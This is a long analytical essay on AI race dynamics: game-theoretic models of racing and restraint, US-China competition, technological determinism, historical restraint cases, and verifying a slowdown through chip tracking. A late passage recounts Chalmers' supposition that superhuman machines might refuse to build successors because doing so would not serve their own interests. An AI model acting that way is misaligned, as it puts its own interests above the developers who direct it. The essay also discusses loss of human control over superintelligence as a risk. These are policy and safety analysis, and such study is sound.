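Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a state might fear from a rival's technological lead. The American-led coalition and the Iraqi army were roughly equal in size, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and perhaps a lead of months if there were a rapid intelligence explosion.

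The value of a military lead depends heavily on how fast the technology would advance. If AI made it advance ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the ordinary rate, but a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. A government might spend a great deal to avoid being defeated by a rival with such a lead, even if it thought defeat was unlikely.

### A game with two players

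Two countries can end up in a race that neither wants. Suppose each must choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0. A shared outcome is worth 50 to each, and so is an even chance of winning or losing. If anyone races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe worth −100 to both. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
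|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 − 200q | 50 − 150q |
| Hold back | 50 | −100q |

At q = 5%, if its rival holds back, a country gets 90 by racing and 50 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 42.5 by racing and −5 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and each gets 42.5, even though each would have got 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

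As the danger grows, the dilemma gets worse until the danger is great enough to remove it. At q = 24%, racing against a restrained rival is still worth 52, slightly more than the 50 each country gets if both show restraint. Both countries therefore race, and each can expect only 14.

When q is above 25%, a country that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too. But if the rival is going to race, the country still does better by racing, because the danger is already there. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country believes the other will do.

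The amount of trust they need is considerable. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability r, it should hold back only when

r < (4q − 1) / (3q)

At q = 30%, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than about 22% likely to race. That limit rises to 50% at q = 40% and to about 67% at q = 50%.

The countries may also disagree about q. A country that thinks it is 10 per cent has reason to race whatever the other does. The other might think it is 40 per cent and wish that neither would race, but once it expects its rival to race, it can choose only between −10 for racing and −40 for holding back. It therefore races too, so the less worried country decides the outcome for both.

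*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule for how high the risk of catastrophe must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If catastrophe is *n* times as bad as winning is good, both measured against mutual restraint, the threshold is 1/(1 + *n*). In the game above, winning is a gain of 50 and catastrophe a loss of 150, so *n* is 3 and the threshold is 25 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if *n* were 9, and 1 per cent if *n* were 99. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. By their estimates, mutual restraint could be stable if they think catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good.

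The worse it would be to lose, the harder it is for rivals to trust each other, although the threshold stays the same. Suppose losing is as bad as catastrophe, at −100, and two racing countries are equally likely to win. At q = 30%, a country should then hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below 12.5 per cent, rather than 22 per cent.

#### What the game leaves out

In this game, a country that races always beats one that holds back. Abraham and colleagues relax that assumption in a similar model, where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second and x is the chance that a careful country still beats one that speeds up. The advantage of racing is then (0.5 − x)(A − B), and mutual restraint is stable if the shared loss from the danger is larger than this advantage. With A at 100 and B at 0, the advantage is 50 if careful countries never win, but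 only 10 if they win 40 per cent of the time. The pressure to cut corners is therefore weak if doing so saves little time, or if the country that comes second can soon use the same technology.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Each can punish the other for abandoning restraint, which helps keep both careful, but the threat is a weaker deterrent when AGI could arrive in the next round. In this model, forecasts of very powerful AI within a year or two make restraint harder to sustain, although in practice they might also persuade governments that the danger is real. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

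Restraint may also delay benefits. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases within their lifetime may value mutual restraint at 20 instead of 50, which would raise the threshold from 25 to 40 per cent.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one racer and 50 per cent with two, because both hurry more. Joining the race is then worth −25 and staying out is worth −20, so holding back is the better response to a reckless rival.

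The two countries' choices may not be independent either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, it convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless, which makes the rival more likely to race. At q = 20%, racing against a restrained rival is worth 60, compared with 50 for mutual restraint, but racing is worth only 20 if it provokes the rival to race too.

Their payoff tables are less convincing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain complete dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is as good as restraint against a restrained rival and still better against a racing one. A country that took its rival's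 choice as fixed would have no reason to hold back, so the case for restraint depends on restraint influencing what the rival does.

### How many rivals there are and what they know

Real developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

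A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does and 0 if there is a disaster, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each has the same chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total for n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

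s = μ / (e × n)

unless that is more than 1, in which case the teams take every precaution. Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety.

Knowledge changes the result. With μ at 1, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
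|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, development is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to make up for it. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows, so a narrow lead leaves very little safety.

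In the rows where enmity is 0.5, however, the teams are safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Under those conditions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

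Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes somebody will build the AI, so it cannot support the claim that rivalry makes a Singularity inevitable. It is more useful for judging which changes would make a race safer. For example, companies that merge or share their discoveries reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

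In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Developers now know much more about each other. In March 2026, according to Heffernan, a public ranking based on users' preferences gave the best American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Companies can still hide what their unreleased models do, but conditions in the industry are now closer to those the table shows as more dangerous.

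Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, so faster development could make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners. Kreps is mostly concerned with miscalculation between states, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. Secrecy might make an AI accident less likely but a war more likely, and neither side has shown which effect is larger.

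### Most technologies are not races

These models all assume a prize for coming first. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that most technologies don't have one that matters to states. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but neither his descendants nor his country came to rule the world because of it. Karl Benz and Henry Ford built lasting car companies, yet Toyota became just as important. All developed countries now have electricity, cars and computers, regardless of who had them first.

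He acknowledged that countries race for particular weapons in wartime, but he considered nuclear weapons unusual because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could usually steal the technology and catch up.

Alexander made an exception for a very fast runaway. If AI could improve itself enough overnight, a country with a six-month lead might gain technology by morning that its rivals could not match. He was sceptical that this would happen while computing was scarce. He also thought that anyone who did expect it should worry most about control, because nobody would have time to check one version of the AI before the next replaced it. He accused some people of inconsistency for treating AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a decisive one when discussing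 China.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who calls AI a race without saying what the winner gets, but many outcomes are possible between one like electricity and an overnight runaway. If AI speeds up research severalfold for a few years, a lead of some months could be worth fighting over even though the competitor that is behind has fairly good AI.

Alexander's point about control still applies to these middle cases. Faster progress makes a lead more valuable but leaves less time for testing. In the two-player game, the value of winning and the probability of catastrophe are independent. In reality they probably rise together, so a more valuable win doesn't necessarily make racing a better choice.

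### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials have talked for years about an AI race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan, which called victory imperative. President Trump said on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

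Aschenbrenner gave the fullest argument for that position. In *Situational Awareness* he accepted that Chinese models were behind in 2024 but expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what AGI meant. He thought China could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead, partly because a close race would leave no time for safety, and he dismissed an international treaty as fanciful.

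He was right that China could compete. By 2026, according to Minval Politika, the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the American ones. He was less accurate about the obstacles. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest computing projects more than chips would, but Qian reports that China's main constraint is still its supply of advanced chips and memory. There is also little public evidence of the great national effort he expected.

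Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China's leaders do not publicly talk or act as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies, which benefit when politicians see regulation as helping China.

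Chinese companies also publish some of their best models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its weights. If the Chinese government thought such a model could decide the balance of power, it probably wouldn't let foreign rivals download it. It might block the publication of a model that was ahead of America's.

Spending is harder to interpret. Heffernan cites a projection of about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance in 2026, less than a seventh of the figure for the five American companies. But some analysts thought Chinese spending was growing by more than 80 per cent a year, and a country that could not buy enough chips would spend less whether or not it wanted to race.

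China's stated plans point to a different goal. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, although it is unclear what the percentages measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and government policy. If policy matters more, China would use extra chips largely to spread AI through its economy, but if the constraints matter more, it would use many of them to train larger models.

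The United States has been inconsistent too. It has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since 2022. According to The Straits Times, it has also accused half a dozen Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, which China's government denies. Yet it has repeatedly loosened the export controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The sales could also reflect lobbying by chipmakers.

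Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races only if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others. By that standard, the case that China is racing is weak. But when a Chinese company shortens its testing in response to an American rival's new model, competition is already leading it to take more risk, even if its government has no plan for superintelligence. Such commercial rivalry can keep the feedback loop going. Whether a government would knowingly accept a large risk of catastrophe to come first is a separate question, and one that is much harder to answer from the evidence about China.

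Rendall and colleagues warn that a real race between the two states would bring three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. People might also lose control of superintelligence, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it.

They question whether a preventive war is likely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was in a runaway. That would give the leading country a strong reason to hide a runaway and its rival a strong reason to spy.

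Aschenbrenner also saw danger in a close race, but he thought a large lead would solve the problem because the leader could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China didn't attack as it fell further behind and the American government were willing to slow down for safety. They see little sign of such willingness in the Trump administration. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States too.

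The leader would also have to decide when it was far enough ahead. In his 2026 appeal for slower development, Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington who favoured a larger lead how large would be enough, none had a clear answer.

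## Whether holding back only lets someone else go first

Rivals with strong reasons to press on may still be able to stop, so Vinge's argument also requires that when one developer holds back, another soon does the same work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make the boldest recent case for this in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. They expect companies to build AI agents that replace human workers entirely, and they think anyone who refuses to help can only wait for others to do it.

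Mechanize's stated aim is to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company gains if readers believe the essay. That is a good reason to check the argument, though it doesn't make any of it false.

Barnett and colleagues rely on four premises. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Once the earlier ones exist, several people usually make the next one independently. Isolated societies end up with much the same technologies. And bans fail when a technology offers quick, very large advantages that nothing else can provide. They think AI offers such advantages because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

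Inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, but this limits their order less than it seems to. If ten inventions all depend on the same earlier one and not on each other, people could make them in any of 3,628,800 orders, or make only some of them. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason why tools for attack have to come before tools for defence. Drago has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individual people.

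### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. The world was going to get the telephone whichever of them arrived first, and accounts differ on who did. Barnett and colleagues put Bell's filing fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, while Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, has Gray arriving three hours before Bell.

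Anyone can pick three striking coincidences from the history of technology, so larger collections are more useful. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes. In 45 per cent of cases, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent, within a year. But such disputes arise only when people claim the same invention, so near-ties are bound to be common among them. A 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists is better evidence. It found that 62 per cent said someone else had anticipated their work at least once. Catalogues of simultaneous discoveries may even undercount them, because scientists often drop a project when they learn that a rival has finished it.

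Kelly also reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton compared 1,546 cases by how many people had made each discovery. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern to expect when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly treats this as support for inevitability, but the same distribution leaves room for inventions that nobody makes. If an average of m people would independently make an invention in some period, the chance that nobody does is e^−m:

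| Average number of inventors (m) | Chance that nobody makes it | Share of completed inventions with more than one inventor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

Even if 42 per cent of inventions had several inventors, people could still be missing more than a third of the inventions open to them in that period, though they might make them later.

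The larger problem is that nobody had asked Hall or Héroult to stop. Their story is good evidence that the world would have had cheap aluminium without Hall, but very weak evidence about what would have happened if every industrial country had banned the process. The history of simultaneous invention is therefore much more useful to an AI researcher who wonders whether resigning would prevent superintelligence than to a government considering a treaty.

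A ban can delay a technology even if it doesn't stop everyone. Suppose that without a ban, five teams per decade would independently build some machine, so the average wait for the first is two years. A ban that deters nine out of ten of them raises the average wait to 20 years, and one that deters 99 out of 100 raises it to 200 years. This assumes that the supply of capable teams stays constant, which is optimistic for AI because computing keeps getting cheaper.

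Kelly's own evidence suggests that the later stages of an invention are easier to prevent than the idea. During the Second World War, six isolated teams found a formula needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as theory, two used it in experiments, and only one of those two built a bomb. Danny Hillis, an inventor Kelly interviewed, estimated that tens of thousands of people may think of an invention, but fewer than a tenth of them imagine how to do it, and usually only one gets it widely adopted. Many people have ideas for a better AI model, but few organisations can pay for enough chips to train one at the frontier.

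In their example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That is a short lag, but several companies in the industry were trying to go as fast as they could. Drago points to earlier decisions that commercial incentives did not require, such as Google's choice to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the donations that funded OpenAI as a non-profit. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, but he doesn't show that, and other people might have made similar choices a little later. It is also much easier to speed up a technology, which one rich donor can do, than to stop it, which may take nearly everybody.

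### Societies that never met

When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a society that had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but he notes that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

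Kelly, with a statistician's help, made a more systematic comparison of the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia). The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.85 with the Americas included. But the list included only inventions that had appeared independently in all three original regions, so it left out anything that one of them had skipped. Only 22 of the 53 also appeared independently in the Americas. The first settlers may have brought some of the others with them, but the figure is little evidence that every society comes up with the same inventions.

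Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that the theory becomes circular if its exceptions are dismissed as not being proper technological civilisations. If a society counts as a civilisation only when it has writing, roads and an army, then all civilisations have them by definition. Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America, had no writing. The record is also biased towards technologies that leave durable remains. Maas mentions wooden towers built in the second century in what is now Peshawar, which were taller than almost anything in Rome but burned down completely. He accepts that recent societies are probably a better guide to our future, but he does not think that justifies ignoring the rest.

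I would expect separate societies to develop some of the same technologies even if people had a lot of choice, because everyone has to eat and iron behaves the same way everywhere. Timing is a bigger problem for technological determinism. People invented farming independently about six times, but thousands of years separated some of those inventions. A new technology could therefore be inevitable eventually, and a ban on it could still last for many lifetimes.

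### Where restraint held and where it failed

Barnett and colleagues admit that countries have held back from some technologies, but they think those technologies had good substitutes or were slow to bring benefits. The six cases below differ a lot in both respects, and in how easily anyone could detect a violation.

| Case | Advantage at stake | Substitutes | Who could check | How long restraint lasted |
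|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence and status | A nuclear-armed ally | International inspectors and spy satellites | Most capable states have abstained since the 1968 treaty, but nine states have the bomb |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Steady electricity with little pollution | Coal, gas and hydropower | Regulators, and anyone who could see a plant | No permits to build new reactors from 1978 to 2012, though old ones kept running |
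| Human cloning | Copies of exceptional people, after a full childhood | Ordinary reproduction and education | National regulators, with no international inspectors | About 30 years since the first cloned sheep |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Almost nobody, as the 1972 treaty set up no inspectorate | Since 1969 for the United States, but the Soviet Union cheated for some two decades |
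| American encryption controls | Private messages and safe online trade | Weaker encryption | Customs officers for devices, almost nobody for software | Strong software spread in the 1990s, and Washington loosened the export rules in 2000 |
| Britain's ban on exporting machinery | Mechanised textile production | Hand labour or locally designed machines | Customs officers | From 1774 to 1843 in law, but Americans had a working copy by 1790 |

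The British and encryption cases are poor tests of whether people can give up a technology, because nobody was trying to. Britain wanted to keep using its spinning machines while denying them to foreigners. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, memorized the designs and took them to America. The American government likewise used strong encryption while trying to keep it from foreigners. It investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, but never charged him, and by then copies were all over the internet. These failures suggest that a country will struggle to keep AI software to itself. They are weaker evidence about a world in which most governments don't want anyone to build a particular system. Even a monopoly can last when secrets spread slowly, as China's control of silk production did for centuries.

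The same objection applies to another of the essay's examples, the attempts by Catholic monarchies to license and censor printing. The monarchies failed to stop Protestantism, but they were trying to control what presses printed, not to do without printing.

Barnett and colleagues are right that nuclear power was easy to restrain because other fuels were available. But high construction costs also accounted for much of the restraint, so it was not purely a choice. Drago usefully adds that people can create substitutes. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years while it was too expensive to compete, and it later became competitive. A government worried about general-purpose AI could similarly fund narrow systems, such as ones that only predict the shapes of proteins. Barnett and colleagues reply in effect that tools which assist people will lose to machines that replace them, because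 a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can make a thousand cleaning robots.

Restraint on human cloning has held up surprisingly well without international inspectors. One critic of the Mechanize essay objected that cloning could give a country very many people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann. That would be an immense advantage, but the first clones would do no useful research for about twenty years, by which time the politicians who paid for them would be out of office. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that cloning is weak evidence about technologies with quick returns. The risk of harming the cloned children also gave scientists a reason to abstain that was unrelated to competition.

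They consider nuclear weapons the true test of restraint and count the outcome as a failure. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. Many other countries could have built them but did without that enormous and irreplaceable military advantage, partly because many could rely on an ally for protection. South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

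If the first superintelligence starts a runaway, limiting the technology to nine countries, as has happened with nuclear weapons, would not prevent a Singularity. Nuclear weapons are good evidence that inspections and alliances can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but not that rivals can stop it from being built in the first place, since the United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany would.

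With biological weapons, which the essay does not mention, one side held back and the other went ahead, much as Vinge would have predicted. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. But the Soviet Union gained very little from its programme, because the United States still had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. The United States lost little by holding back because biological weapons were not decisive.

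Drago argues that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology offered no decisive advantage. They could avoid this problem by rating how large the advantage was, how quickly it would come and what substitutes existed before knowing whether people adopted the technology. Nobody seems to have done that for a large sample, and it would be difficult because technologies that people declined early leave few records. For the same reason, any list of famous cases will probably make restraint look rarer than it was.

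### When competition decides

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more careful form of determinism, based on a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. States and companies whose technology makes them stronger or richer tend to defeat their rivals, or their rivals copy them. Over time, ways of living that don't compete well disappear, even if people would have preferred them. Dafoe thought determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Competition may leave few options over centuries and across continents, but within a single laboratory over five years, people make choices that matter.

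On this account, determinism holds only where competition is severe enough to punish those who abstain before they can change their minds. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that this pressure comes from the structure of world politics, because leaders promote new technology when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. The pressure therefore changes with the distribution of power. Their argument is about adopting technology, which states mostly get from abroad, so it doesn't directly explain who will invent something first.

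Even under severe pressure, states do not all respond in the same way. In the second half of the nineteenth century, foreign powers threatened both China and Japan, but only Japan began a comprehensive programme of modernisation. A determinist can answer that Japan defeated China in 1895 as a result. That is a fair description of competitive selection, but it took decades, during which a very large state did not do what competition supposedly required.

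How long a country could safely abstain from advanced AI depends on how much growth it would give up. If its economy grew by 2 per cent a year and an equally large rival's grew by 3 per cent, the rival's would be a third larger after 30 years. A government could accept that gap. If AI raised the rival's growth to 12 per cent, the rival's economy would be more than 16 times as large by then, and the abstaining country would depend on its rival's goodwill. Barnett and colleagues assume something closer to the second case. They may be right, but even then the comparison applies only to a country that abstains alone, since neither would fall behind the other if both abstained.

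Dafoe's mechanism favours whatever technology helps a state or company compete, whether or not it is good for people. Another critic of the Mechanize essay accepts much of technological determinism but finds it alarming, because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may have less reason to treat them well. The critic also disputes the image of water running downhill, since a great deal of water is still in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Even when an outcome is likely, its effects depend on how it comes about. Britain was probably going to lose its empire in any case, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India drove millions of people from their homes.

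The essay argues much more briefly that full automation is desirable, citing medical cures, abundance and relief from suffering. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett gave a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Barnett has argued that people could live on investments, welfare and charity instead. That may be so, but it depends on political choices, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's view that such choices have little influence.

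### How people might decline to build it

David Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that someone chose not to cause it or actively prevented it. In his 2010 analysis of the Singularity, he called such reasons "motivational defeaters" and distinguished them from situational ones, such as a war that destroys the laboratories or a shortage of energy.

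Most people might lose their enthusiasm as superhuman machines got closer. Governments might prevent the work by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubted that they could do so indefinitely. He also considered that the machines might decline to build their successors, a possibility that Vinge's argument about human rivalry leaves out. Their designers might have made them reluctant, or they might conclude that a more intelligent successor would not serve their interests. This could interrupt the loop after humans had built the first superhuman machine.

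The obvious reply is that a single machine that tries to build better ones would be enough. Chalmers agreed that this was probably right if that machine came first, but he thought other superhuman machines might be able to restrain it if it came later. The order in which developers build different kinds of AI could therefore matter, and the Mechanize essay says this order is one of the things people can't change.

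Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, about preventing superhuman AI. They agreed that their government would not try, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This is almost exactly Vinge's argument, made by people close to the institution that would have to act. But their answer concerns prevention by the United States alone, and they might have answered differently if Chalmers had asked about a treaty that the foreign power had also signed.

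Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who has written about how humans could gradually lose power to AI, thinks the Mechanize essay is wrong to treat humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He sees a long trend towards more deliberate collective choice and wants people to build technology that helps with coordination. One commenter replied that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50. I think the reply is mostly right about a change across a whole civilisation, but governments don't need one to restrain a single expensive industry. They have made arms-control treaties with much cruder tools.

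Researchers can also simply refuse to work on frontier AI. Drago argues that few people can advance it, so their decisions about where to work matter, and he cites a reported offer from Meta of more than a billion dollars to a single researcher. He thinks a company that truly believed its technology was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone, but such a company might still recruit to profit from being first. Still, the essay's invitation to engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable" makes sense only if their work affects when the technology arrives, in which case enough of them leaving can delay it.

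### What a delay would be worth

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but deny that they can forgo it entirely. They are probably right that permanent prevention is very hard. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in any decade. It would have an 80 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 51 per cent chance of lasting thirty, and an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century. So a ban that is very unlikely to prevent a technology permanently can still be quite a good way to delay it for ten years.

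One developer pausing alone can gain much less time. If the leader is six months ahead and pauses for two years, the pause delays the first superintelligence by at most six months, provided the next developer continues at its old pace. The delay could be longer if followers depend on copying the leader's work, or shorter if they speed up because they see a chance to win. In this case the leader does let someone else go first, but its pause may also delay the first superintelligence.

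Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of roughly 8 billion. If superintelligence would end all death the moment it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean about 600 million deaths that it would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. A thirty-year delay would have to cut the risk by more than 22.5 points. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, these thresholds fall to 0.75 and 2.25 points.

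Those numbers exclude future generations, and including them would make delay look far better because extinction would prevent all of their lives. They also exclude benefits other than longer life, which would make delay look worse. The calculation also assumes that the risk falls with time, but the risk depends on what people do in the meantime. If making superintelligence safe takes 15 years of research that people can do with existing models, a 10-year delay might be too short, while 30 years might be enough. If researchers can learn what they need only from much more capable systems, a ban that stops everyone well short of those systems could waste most of the time it gains.

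The effect of a delay also depends on what it restricts. If a treaty stops companies from training larger models but lets them keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when it ends. They could then make years of postponed progress in a few months, which would bring Vinge's hard takeoff closer. Limiting the supply of chips too would reduce that danger, but it would hold back medical research and other uses of AI that few people want to stop.

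## Whether rivals can slow down together

In the stag hunt, holding back makes sense only for a player who expects the others to hold back too. Rival companies and states rarely trust each other that much, so an agreement between them needs a measurable limit, a way to detect breaches, a penalty for breaches, and few enough parties that they can watch one another.

Good detection can make up for a weak penalty. Suppose a secret breach is worth G to the cheat, getting caught costs C, and the chance of getting caught is p. Cheating pays when

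(1 − p) × G > p × C

If a cheat has a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty equal to the gain is just enough to deter it, but at 10% the penalty has to be nine times the gain. Few penalties would be that large for a government that expected superintelligence to let it dominate every rival, so an agreement would depend mostly on detecting cheating. It would also have to be detected early, because nobody could punish a state that had already won.

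Each extra party to a slowdown agreement adds a chance of failure. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 90 per cent with two parties, 74 per cent with six and 36 per cent with twenty. AI is a fairly easy case in this respect for now, because two governments, the American and the Chinese, have authority over nearly all the frontier developers.

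### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. A good Nvidia chip from 2022 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips 29 days, or 10,000 chips more than nine months.

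Inspectors checking a joint slowdown would want to know where the chips are and what they are doing. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of a 2025 proposal, lists several measures that could help. Chips could report their location, stop working outside an approved area, or prove to an outsider which software they are running. Limits on networking could prevent small groups of chips from working together as one large computer, and tamper-resistant casings would make these measures harder to disable.

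If a register of five million chips lost track of just 2 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the 29-day run. Inspections of known sites would not find them. An inspector who visited a random tenth of the known data centres each month would have a 72 per cent chance of visiting any particular one within a year, but no chance of visiting an unlisted site.

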